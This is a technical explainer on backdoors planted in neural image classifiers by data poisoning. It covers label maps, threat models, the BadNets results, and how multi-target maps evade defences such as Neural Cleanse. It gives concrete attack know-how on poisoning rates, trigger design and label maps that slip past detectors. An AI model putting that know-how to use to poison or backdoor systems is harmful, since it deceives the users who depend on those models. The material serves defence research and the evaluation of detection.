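# All-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific backdoors in classifiers: specifying, reproducing, measuring and detecting them

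## What a backdoored classifier is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes: photographs of road signs into types of sign, say, or scans of handwriting into digits. A backdoored classifier does this job normally until an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger, and then returns a label that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger may be a few pixels, a sticker or a pair of glasses. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a recogniser of US road signs with such a backdoor, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

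### From image to label

The classifiers that matter here are neural networks. A network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. The vector that reaches the final layer is the input's representation, written $h(x)$ for an input $x$. The final layer turns it into one score per class, the logits:

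$$z = W\,h(x) + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per class, and the logit of class $k$ is the dot product of row $k$ with the representation, plus the offset $b_k$. Finally, the softmax rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities. It preserves their order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. In the digit recogniser that Gu and colleagues used, the representation has 512 entries and $W$ has ten rows.

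Because the final layer only applies this linear step, an image gets label $t$ only if its representation lies in the region where the logit of $t$ exceeds all the others. A trigger must therefore move the representation into that region.

The weights come from training. The developer collects a training set, a list of inputs with their correct labels, and picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. An algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on a test set of images not used in training.

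### Poisoning the training set

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to change the training data and leave the training procedure as it is. The attacker picks a trigger and a label map $S$, which gives the label that triggered images of each true class should receive. The attacker then takes some training images, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, replaces the true label $y$ with $S(y)$, and adds the altered copies $x'$ to the training set. The poisoning rate is the altered share of the training set. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that experiments usually use rates of 1% and 5%. In a training set of 50,000 images, that means 500 or 2,500 poisoned images.

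Training on the mixture minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(F(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(F(x'),\,S(y)\big)$$

where $F$ is the network and $L$ the loss. The two sums conflict only if the network cannot tell a triggered image from a clean one. If it can, one set of weights makes both small. Gu and colleagues offer a picture of why this should be possible. Imagine one network that classifies, a second that only detects the trigger, and a merging layer that overrides the first whenever the second fires. An attacker usually cannot bolt on extra parts, since the user specifies the architecture, but the weights of a single ordinary network can do the work of all three. In their digit models, some first-layer filters seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. In the road-sign models they found no such filters, but did find three groups of neurons, deeper in the network,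 that fired only when the trigger was there.

For digit images, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. On clean images, the models' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases it was slightly lower.

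### Why clean test images do not reveal it

A test score is an average over images without the trigger, and the first of the two sums above trains the network on such images. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner of the picture is dark in every unmodified digit, so no number of ordinary test digits could have set off the backdoor. A user who knew that the trigger was one bright pixel could try all 784 positions in the image, but a user who knew only that there might be a trigger would have to consider patterns of any size, shape and colour.

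Backdoors differ from the cruder kind of poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers can usually detect this cruder poisoning by monitoring ordinary performance metrics.

The road-sign models complicate this a little. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honestly trained network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, close enough to seem acceptable. But on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attack assigned to stop signs with a trigger, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7%. Comparing the models class by class might have raised suspicion, but users who outsource training seldom have an honestly trained model for comparison and may look only at the average.

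Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, computed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish an adversarial change, which works on the one image it was computed for, from a trigger, which works on many images and only because somebody trained the model to respond to it. However, NIST also describes universal perturbations, which are single small patterns that make an untampered network misclassify most images. Finding a pattern that fools a model therefore does not prove that anyone planted it, which complicates every detection method that searches for triggers.

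### Who trains the model

Two threat models, meaning two sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do, cover most of the literature.

In the first case, the attacker trains the model. The user sends an architecture and a dataset to a cloud service, or downloads a finished network, and accepts it if its accuracy on held-back images reaches some threshold. The attacker may do anything that meets the threshold and keeps the architecture, including adding data, changing the learning rate or setting weights by hand. A few of the digit attacks by Gu and colleagues trained properly only after they changed the learning rate or the batch size. Adapting a downloaded model to a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, the resulting model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish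 signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A model derived in the same way from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

In the second threat model, the user trains the classifier and the attacker supplies only some of the data. The attacker has much less control, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can be enough, even without knowledge of the architecture or the rest of the training set. Against face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images, some 50 poisoned images, less than 0.01% of the total, gave a success rate above 90%. One insider on a data-collection team could add that many. The trigger could be a physical object such as a pair of reading glasses, so that different people wearing them would all be identified as the same person. Some attackers who supply data cannot choose its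 labels. A malware author who submits files to a threat-intelligence platform, for example, gets whatever labels the antivirus tools assign. Attacks that work under this restriction, called clean-label attacks, typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST.

*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), splits the first threat model in two, according to whether the user hires a training platform or adopts a finished model. It also notes that an attacker who controls the training can use any attack that needs only control of the data. Similarly, a user who trained the model can use defences that need only the finished model, but someone who downloaded only the weights can't use defences that need the training set.

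### What a defender may hold

A defender who trained the classifier on other people's data has the most access. They can search the full training set, which includes the poisoned images, though nothing marks which ones those are. NIST lists several methods that look for training examples whose representations are separated from the rest, and warns that these methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data. This defender can also change the training procedure, or discard suspicious data and retrain.

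A user who downloaded the model has its weights and, in most papers, a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. Wang and colleagues start from this position with Neural Cleanse, which uses optimisation to search a model for a trigger. Many other defences start from the same position, and nearly 60% of those that Abad and colleagues reviewed are applied only after training. Abad and colleagues call the clean set a standard assumption, whatever other access the defender has. It is reasonable for many users, because anyone who intends to deploy a sign recogniser can photograph and label some signs. It is less reasonable when a method requires clean images from the original training set, which the publisher of a model may never release.

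Some defenders have less access. The defender in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) has no images, clean or poisoned, and cannot see the final layer's weights. This defender can only feed vectors into that layer and read the logits. A customer of an online service has even less access and can only submit inputs and receive labels or scores. Li and colleagues note that this customer can still blur or crop an image before submitting it.

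A defender can also screen the images a model receives once it is in service. Some of them may carry the real trigger, which no set of clean images contains, so the defender can examine the actual attack instead of guessing at it. But the defender has to decide about each image quickly and without knowing its true label, and if the attacker waits for one important occasion, the first triggered image may be the only one.

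These differences matter when comparing published results. A detector that needs the training set may separate clean models from backdoored ones very well, but a hospital that bought its classifier from a vendor can't use it if the vendor didn't supply that data.

### Three image sets and one assumption

Most of the experiments use a few small public datasets. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in 10 classes. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and 32 pixels square, with 6,000 images in each of its 10 classes. GTSRB (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *Man vs. Computer*, 2012) is a German traffic-sign benchmark with 51,840 images in 43 classes of quite unequal size. Its images come from about ten hours of video shot from a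 car and include 30 frames of each physical sign, so a handful of clean GTSRB images may be less varied than it looks.

The number of ways to choose a class to attack and a different target label grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 with 10 classes to 1,806 with 43.

All three datasets are small by current standards. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, against about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. When they re-ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only one brought the attack success rate (the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label) close to zero while leaving the model usable. Good results on a dataset of ten digits are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a large classifier.

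The literature also tends to assume a particular label map. The usual image backdoor, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes it, sends any image with the trigger to one target label. Wang and colleagues build this into their definition of a backdoor. They also assume that most of a model's labels are untouched, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not risk planting many backdoors in one model. Under these assumptions, a defender can measure, for each label, how small a pattern will push images of every other class into it, and suspect any label for which the pattern is unusually small.

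The attacker can choose a rule $S$ that detection may miss, because $S$ can be any function of the true class. If $S$ sends every digit $i$ to $i+1$, every label is a target, so there may be no outlier to find. If $S$ changes only stop signs, the trigger need not affect any other sign, and a search for a pattern that changes every sign's label may miss it. Gu and colleagues ran the $i+1$ attack on digits in 2017, and their Post-it backdoor applied only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an attacker might restrict the trigger to certain classes to avoid detection.

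Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, complained that almost all defences assumed a single target label. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, tested six well-known defences on CIFAR-10 models. Against a backdoor with one target label, the defences cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.1% or less. When the same trigger led to several labels, the rate stayed above 70% in half of the settings they tried. These results cover one small dataset and one network design, but the trigger was a plain white square throughout and only the label map changed, so a clever trigger is unlikely to explain the difference. The question is therefore what a defender with given resources can still find out about a model when the attacker may have chosen ten target labels, or one target label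 for a single source class.

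## Specifying which classes change, and to what

It is easier to reason about a label map after splitting it into class pairs. A class pair, written s to t, joins one source class to the target class that the attacker wants its triggered images to receive. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, define a backdoor by a function $\delta$, which puts the trigger into an image, and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of class pairs that all share this trigger:

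$$\mathcal{A}=\{(s_1,t_1),\dots,(s_n,t_n)\},\qquad s_i\neq t_i,\qquad s_i\neq s_j \text{ whenever } i\neq j$$

Each source class must have exactly one target, and the target must be a different class. If some triggered 7s were labeled 1 and others 4, no network could classify both groups correctly, because nothing in the images distinguishes them.

The function $\delta$ can take many forms. For a sticker it is

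$$\delta(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot u$$

where $u$ is the picture of the sticker, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the pixels the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a faint pattern $v$ spread over the whole picture, $\delta$ adds $v$ to $x$ and clips the result to the allowed range of pixel values.

Since each source class has exactly one target, the set of pairs carries the same information as a label map:

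$$S(y)=\begin{cases} t & \text{if } (y,t)\in\mathcal{A}\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The definition by Xiang and colleagues requires triggered images from the source classes to get their target labels and clean images to get their true labels, but it leaves open what should happen to triggered images from other classes. The second line sets $S(y)=y$ for those classes, so their triggered images must also get their true labels, which takes extra work from the attacker.

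A label map describes how the finished model behaves, and the wrong labels in the training set need not follow it. The FLIP attack changes only labels, not images. The attacker trains "expert" models on an ordinary backdoored copy of the data, then looks for label changes on the clean images that push a new model along the same training path. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a FLIP attack that changed 1,500 labels and was meant to make a model classify triggered trucks as deer. Of those changes, 1,297 were to images of trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". A defender who expects every wrong label to match the class pair would therefore miss some of them.

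### The named attacks as sets of pairs

Most of the names in the literature refer to particular forms of $\mathcal{A}$. The table shows an example of each for a classifier with five classes, numbered 0 to 4. Each row gives the label the attacker wants triggered images of each true class to receive.

| Attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Class pairs | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
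| One-to-one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Many-to-one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Several-to-several | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All-to-all, cyclic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All-to-all, random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All-to-X, with X = 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The all-to-one backdoor has four pairs rather than five because images of class 2 already have the label 2. The one-to-one, many-to-one and several-to-several rows are source-specific because, in each, at least one class keeps its label without being the target of every other class. Xiang and colleagues call many-to-one "X-to-one" and mention "partial backdoor" as another name. They also test several-to-several maps with randomly chosen pairs, up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on GTSRB. A 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, separates "class-specific"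 from "class-agnostic" backdoors, which is roughly the distinction between source-specific and all-to-one.

The cyclic all-to-all map is $S(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$ for $K$ classes, so the last class maps to class 0. Xiang and colleagues generalise it to a random permutation, in which each label is the target of exactly one class. Permutations that leave any class unchanged are excluded by the rule against mapping a class to itself.

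In their 2025 paper on attacks with several target classes, Wang and colleagues study the all-to-X attack, which divides all $K$ classes into X groups and gives each group its own target. They write the label map as $\mathcal{G}$. With X = 1 the attack is all-to-one, and with X = $K$ it is all-to-all. One of their CIFAR-10 maps with X = 2 turns triggered cats, dogs and frogs into trucks and the other seven classes into dogs, so dogs and trucks swap labels. Their example with X = 10 swaps airplane with dog, automobile with deer, bird with truck, cat with ship and frog with horse.

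The survey by Li and colleagues uses a coarser division, in which a backdoor is all-to-one if every triggered image has the same label and all-to-all if different triggered images have different labels. Under that rule, a backdoor that affects only stop signs counts as all-to-one, and a map with two targets counts as all-to-all. A reader therefore cannot tell from the names alone which classes the trigger affects.

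### One trigger or several

Every row of the table uses a single trigger. An attacker can also reach several targets by planting several triggers, and papers often describe both designs as "multi-target". In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a recogniser of 1,283 faces with three triggers. Lipstick made the model identify anyone as person 1, an eyebrow highlighter as person 5 and sunglasses as person 8, with success rates of 91.5%, 91.4% and 100%. Each trigger sends everyone to a single target, so the network contains three all-to-one backdoors.

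Let $S(y,k)$ be the label for an input with true class $y$ and trigger $k$. In the face model $S(y,k)=t_k$, so the label depends only on the trigger. An all-to-all backdoor has only one trigger, so the label depends on the true class. To implement $t_k$, the network only has to recognise the trigger, whereas for an all-to-all map it also has to work out what the picture shows.

Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, using a defence that amplifies some of a network's parameters and looks for images whose label stays the same. With a separate trigger for each target, the attack success rate after the defence was below 40% for 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets. With one trigger and a target that depends on the image's original class, it was 5.9% for two targets, 43.0% for five, 51.6% for eight and 72.5% for ten. The averages for five and eight targets are uncertain because their standard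 deviations are around 35 points, but the gap at ten targets is large and those runs were much more consistent. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that models with one trigger per target were easy to detect.

Several triggers let an attacker choose which class an input is mistaken for. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose office doors open by face recognition. A thief who wants to enter several managers' offices needs the system to mistake one face for several people. A single trigger with a label map gives the thief only the one identity assigned to the thief's own class, whereas a trigger for each manager lets the thief choose among them. Hou and colleagues also plant several triggers per target, any one of which is enough, so the backdoor still works if a defender destroys one.

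Triggers can also share a target. Veldanda and colleagues built a second face model in which lipstick, highlighter and sunglasses all led to person 4. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) calls this arrangement "all-to-one multi-trigger". *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that hides a pattern in each of an image's three colour channels and works only if all three are present. By the definition above, that is one trigger in three parts. The paper also describes a version with a different target for each channel, which again amounts to three all-to-one backdoors.

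An attacker can combine several triggers with a class-dependent map. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 model, each with its own share of the poisoned images. At a total poisoning rate of 10%, the average success rate was 98.5% when all ten triggers led to one label and 88.0% when all ten used the cyclic map. At a total rate of 0.2%, the averages were 33.3% and 3.0%, respectively.

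### The BadNets experiments

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tried one-to-one and all-to-all attacks, and a random variant that does not fit the definition of a label map.

Before tampering, the digit recogniser classified 99.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly. Of the 90 one-to-one backdoored models, the worst was the one meant to relabel 1 as 5. Its attack failed on 0.09% of triggered images, which is about one image, since there are about 1,000 test images per digit.

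The all-to-all model, trained to label each triggered digit $i$ as $i+1$, failed to do so on 0.56% of triggered images, averaged over the ten digits. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network. Increasing the share of triggered images in the training set made the backdoor more reliable but reduced clean accuracy. The attack still worked when that share was only 10%.

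The error rates for individual digits give a clue to what the networks learned. The honest network misread 1.19% of nines, its hardest digit. A backdoored network that first recognises a nine and then swaps its label should fail on triggered nines about as often as it misreads clean ones. The all-to-all model did, with an error of 0.99% on both. The one-to-one models backdoored to mislabel nines, however, failed on fewer than 0.09% of the triggered ones. They are unlikely to have become more than ten times better at recognising nines, so they probably relied on the trigger and hardly checked the digit.

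If so, the trigger would have changed the model's output on other digits too. Gu and colleagues did not report its effect on them, so their results do not show whether a model trained to classify triggered 1s as 5s would also have classified a triggered 3 as a 5. A trigger meant for one class can also affect others, which is a known problem in building source-specific test models.

The road-sign results show the same pattern. The training data were 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. Gu and colleagues scaled each of the three stickers to the size of the stop sign. The models trained to read such signs as speed limits gave these results:

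| Sticker | Stop sign with sticker labelled speed-limit | Clean stop sign labelled stop |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 88.4% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 89.9% |

All three models assigned the attacker's label to triggered stop signs more reliably than they classified clean ones correctly. Gu and colleagues give no figure for warning signs with a sticker, so it is again unclear how specific the backdoor was to stop signs.

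In the random-target variant, every triggered sign got one of the two wrong labels at random. No label map describes this, because the label isn't a function of the true class. There is also no attack success rate to compute, only a loss of accuracy. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) would classify this as an untargeted attack, one that aims at wrong predictions in general rather than at a specific class. With the yellow square as trigger, the model's accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones. A network trained without the backdoor scored 90.0% and 82.0%, so a sticker lowers accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor.

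An accuracy of 1.3% is far below the roughly 33% that random guessing among three classes would give. To be wrong on nearly every triggered sign in all three classes, the network must still recognise the sign and then output a different class.

A backdoor without a fixed target also makes sense when the user intends to retrain the model for a new list of labels. The rule "stop to speed-limit" does not apply to a Swedish classifier with five different categories, but a loss of accuracy can carry over. Gu and colleagues strengthened this effect by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that fired on the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered the retrained Swedish model's accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. A factor of 100 lowered it to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean signs, and a user would probably reject a model with such low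 clean accuracy.

"Random" has other meanings in other papers. For Xiang and colleagues, a random all-to-all map is a permutation that the attacker draws once and then keeps. In their ten-trigger study, Li and colleagues describe an "All2Random" mode in which the attacker draws the new label from all $K$ classes, and they report an average success rate of 86.4% at a 10% poisoning rate. That would be impossible if the attacker drew a new label for every test image, since no classifier can predict a one-in-ten draw 86% of the time. Either the attacker draws once per trigger, which makes this a set of all-to-one backdoors, or the figure measures something other than a match with the drawn label.

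### Three meanings of "single target"

Gu and colleagues call their one-to-one experiment a "single target attack". The attack also has only one source class, which a reader who knows the later literature can easily miss. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) still uses the phrase as BadNets does, for one source and one target. In its test of such a model, Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0, 1 and 2, but the real target was 7.

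Most later authors use "single-target" to mean all-to-one. Wang and colleagues write of "single-target All-to-One" attacks, and the "single-target" model in *NNoculation* classifies every triggered face as person 4. Hou and colleagues use the term more broadly and count even the cyclic all-to-all attack as single-target, because each input can be misclassified into only one class.

| Who uses the phrase | Which triggered images change | Number of target classes in the model |
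|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Those of one source class | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Those of every class except the target | 1 |
| Hou and colleagues | Those of every class, in the cyclic case | As many as there are classes |

Descriptions of BadNets show the same confusion. None of the attacks in the 2017 paper was all-to-one, but Li and colleagues write in their survey that the method gives poisoned images the attacker's target label, and Hou and colleagues describe it as a white square plus one predefined label. Both are fair descriptions of what people now call "a BadNets attack". When a results table lists "BadNets", the name usually identifies the trigger, not the label map.

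### How many maps there are

With ten classes, there are 10 possible all-to-one backdoors, one per target, and 90 one-to-one backdoors. If the attacker may send any group of source classes to one target, each target has 511 non-empty groups drawn from the other nine classes. That gives 5,110 maps, including the 10 all-to-one and 90 one-to-one maps.

There are far more permutations that move every class, called derangements. Their number is the whole number closest to $K!/e$, which is 1,334,961 for ten classes, and the cyclic map is one of them. If each of the ten classes can go to any of the ten labels, including its own, there are $10^{10}$ maps, of which $10^{10}-1$ change at least one class.

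| Label maps | Formula | 10 classes | 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | $K$ | 10 | 43 |
| One-to-one | $K(K-1)$ | 90 | 1,806 |
| Any map with a single target | $K(2^{K-1}-1)$ | 5,110 | about $1.9\times10^{14}$ |
| Permutations that move every class | nearest whole number to $K!/e$ | 1,334,961 | about $2.2\times10^{52}$ |
| Any map that changes at least one class | $K^K-1$ | 9,999,999,999 | about $1.7\times10^{70}$ |

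At one second per test, a defender would need about 317 years to test every map counted in the last row for ten classes, but only a minute and a half to test the 90 class pairs. Real tests are much slower, but the ratio matters more than the absolute times. Testing pairs is enough in principle, because every map that changes any class contains at least one of the 90 pairs, and a map's pairs determine it completely.

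A search over all pairs returns 90 patterns, each computed separately, and some may be small even in a network without a backdoor because certain classes are easy to confuse. The definition at the start of this section suggests how to tell which small patterns come from a backdoor. If the pairs 3 to 4 and 8 to 9 belong to the same backdoor, they share a trigger, so a pattern found for one should also work for the other. Xiang and colleagues built their detector on this idea.

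## Making test models with an all-to-all backdoor, and why it is harder

To test a defence against all-to-all backdoors, a tester needs models that contain one. The tester poisons the training set as for an all-to-one backdoor, but takes images from every class and relabels them with the cyclic map. The resulting backdoor is usually less reliable than an all-to-one backdoor with the same trigger, and some attempts have barely worked.

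The likely reason is that the network must both detect the trigger and identify the true class $i$, while an all-to-one backdoor only requires detecting the trigger. In their 2025 study of attacks with several target classes, Wang and colleagues say that a network must first recognise the original class of a triggered image. They do not prove this, but a short calculation shows how far it holds.

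### Why a fixed shift is not enough

The simplest effect a trigger could have inside a network is to add the same vector $r$ to the representation of every image. Because the final layer is linear, the logits would then also change by the same amount for every image:

$$z(\delta(x)) = W\,(h(x)+r)+b = z(x)+v,\qquad v=Wr$$

Suppose a network works like this and classifies at least one clean image of each class correctly. For such an image of class $i$, let $m_i = z_i(x)-z_{i+1}(x)$ be the clean margin, the lead of the correct logit over the next class's logit. It is positive, since the network classifies the image correctly. For the triggered copy to get the label $i+1$, the shift must more than cancel that lead:

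$$v_{i+1}-v_i \;>\; m_i \;>\; 0$$

There is one such inequality for each of the $K$ classes, and in the last one class 0 follows class $K-1$. When we add all $K$ inequalities, the left side is zero, because every entry of $v$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the right side is the sum of the margins, which is positive. Zero cannot exceed a positive number, so no fixed shift, however large, produces the cyclic map.

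Swapping two classes $a$ and $b$ fails for the same reason, because $v_b-v_a$ and $v_a-v_b$ would both have to be positive. With two classes, the swap is the exclusive-or function, which no linear rule can compute.

The argument covers every label map that contains a loop through two or more classes, such as 0 to 1 to 2 to 0. A map that changes the label of every class must contain such a loop because the number of classes is finite. Even if such a map has only two target classes, it swaps them, because images of each need a new label and the other is the only one available. An all-to-one map avoids the loop because the target class keeps its own label.

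For a single class pair, however, a fixed shift can be enough. Take a classifier with three classes and one typical image of each:

| True class | Clean logits | After adding (−4, 0, 0) | After adding (0, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2, 0), label 0 | (1, 2, 0), label 1 | (5, 8, 0), label 1 |
| 1 | (0, 5, 0), label 1 | (−4, 5, 0), label 1 | (0, 11, 0), label 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 5), label 2 | (−4, 0, 5), label 2 | (0, 6, 5), label 1 |

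The first shift changes only class 0 and turns it into class 1, which is a one-to-one backdoor. The shift is the same whatever the image's class. It lowers the logit of class 0, which changes the label only for images that the model would otherwise assign to class 0, and those images get the class with the second-highest logit. Here that class happens to be 1, but with clean logits of (5, 0, 2) the same shift would have produced the label 2. The second shift gives an all-to-one backdoor with target class 1. So whether a source-specific backdoor needs to combine the two facts depends on which classes are close to each other, but an all-to-all backdoor always needs to.

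Deep networks can do this because their earlier layers are not linear. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the network has recognised class $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be 1 if it has detected the trigger. A layer can then compute

$$a_i=\max(0,\;c_i+\tau-1),\qquad z_j=c_j+2\,a_{j-1}$$

with class $K-1$ preceding class 0. The unit $a_i$ equals 1 only if the image shows class $i$ and carries the trigger. A clean image of class $i$ has a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. With the trigger, the logit of class $i+1$ rises to 2 and wins. Real networks need not contain such tidy units, but the construction shows that one ordinary layer is enough, so an all-to-all backdoor does not require an unusually large network. It does require one combination per class, ten for CIFAR-10. An all-to-one backdoor needs none, since the network can add $2\tau$ directly to the logit of the target.

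### The accuracy ceiling

The construction also suggests a limit on how well an all-to-all backdoor can work, because the values $c_i$ reflect the class the network recognises, which may be wrong. On CIFAR-10 the cyclic map should turn a triggered cat into a deer, but if the network mistakes the cat for a dog, it outputs frog, the class after dog.

Let $\hat y$ be the class the network recognises in a triggered image and $y$ the true class. The network gives the image the label $S(\hat y)$, so the attack succeeds when $S(\hat y)=S(y)$. If $S$ is a permutation, that happens only when $\hat y=y$, so the success rate equals the network's accuracy at recognising triggered images. If $S$ is all-to-one, the attack succeeds whatever class the network recognises. If $S$ has a few targets, only some recognition mistakes make the attack fail. For example, confusing a cat with a dog doesn't matter if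 $S$ maps both to truck.

Published results follow this pattern fairly closely. In *BAN*, a paper on a backdoor defence, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models with three attacks that use inconspicuous triggers. WaNet warps the image slightly, the input-aware attack computes a different pattern for each image, and Bpp reduces the number of colour levels. In *Impart*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give comparable figures for two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. The LIRA and WB attacks require full access to the model.

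| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy of the all-to-all model | All-to-all success | All-to-one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | WaNet | 99.39% | 98.32% | 98.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 93.60% | 91.86% | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 92.96% | 90.62% | 97.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bpp | 94.45% | 84.68% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 74.50% | 74.05% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bpp | 75.44% | 73.71% | 100% |
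| Tiny-ImageNet | LIRA | 58% | 59% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WB | 58% | 58% | 99% |

The Tiny-ImageNet rows show the difference most clearly. With an all-to-all backdoor, networks that classify only 58% of clean images correctly give the attacker's label to 58% or 59% of triggered images, while the same two attacks reach 99% or more with a single target. On GTSRB, where the network classifies almost all clean images correctly, the two kinds of backdoor have similar success rates.

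A model's accuracy sets an upper limit on the all-to-all success rate, but the actual rate can be much lower. For Bpp on CIFAR-10, it is ten points below the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues list a success rate of about 94% for the same attack and dataset with 20% of the training images poisoned, so the shortfall probably comes from the training set-up rather than a limit of the attack.

The ceiling also assumes that the trigger carries no information about the class. Zhao and colleagues exceeded it by dropping this assumption. Their attack uses a second network, trained on the same clean data, to compute a faint pattern for each image that pushes it towards its target class. The attacker knows the image's class and chooses the target accordingly, so the pattern can include a hint about the target and the victim network no longer has to recognise the class by itself. On CIFAR-100, one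 version reached a success rate of 92.94% on a model with a clean accuracy of 75.62%. To check that the patterns were not just adversarial examples, they tested them on a network without a backdoor, which gave the attacker's label only 2.86% of the time.

This is consistent with the explanation, because the trigger now varies with the target, much as in a model with a separate trigger for each target. For testing, though, a model made this way is a poor stand-in for an all-to-all backdoor with one trigger, since the network no longer has to combine the two facts.

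### How many poisoned images each class pair gets

An all-to-all backdoor also has fewer examples to learn each of its rules from. With a training set of $N$ images, a poisoning rate $\rho$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ class pairs, the average pair gets

$$\frac{\rho N}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images out of 50,000, or ten for each of the ten pairs. In an all-to-one attack, the same 100 images all teach one rule, that the trigger means class $t$.

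Wang and colleagues measured the effect with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and a 3-by-3-pixel white square as the trigger. They used the cyclic map for ten targets and random maps for two and five targets. The success rates below are all from models with no defence.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per source class, about | One target | Two targets | Five targets | Ten targets |
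|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 87.8% | below 72% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 250 | 97.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

At the higher rate, going from one target to two lowers attack success by about eight points, and going from two to ten lowers it by only 2.5 more. That fits the calculation above, in which a map that moves every class needs the combination as soon as it has two targets. At the lower rate, success keeps falling after the second target, and going from one target to ten lowers it by 44 points, compared with 11 at the higher rate. At an intermediate rate of 0.5%, the cyclic attack reached 75.9%, so raising the number of images per pair from ten to 25 recovered most of the loss.

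In the same study, a ResNet-18 trained without poisoned images scored 91.7% on clean images. Even with 250 poisoned images per pair, the ten-target backdoor's success rate was five points below that ceiling. The backdoor hardly reduced clean accuracy. In separate runs with label maps they chose themselves, Wang and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of backdoored and clean models differed by less than half a point at every poisoning rate from 0.2% to 1%.

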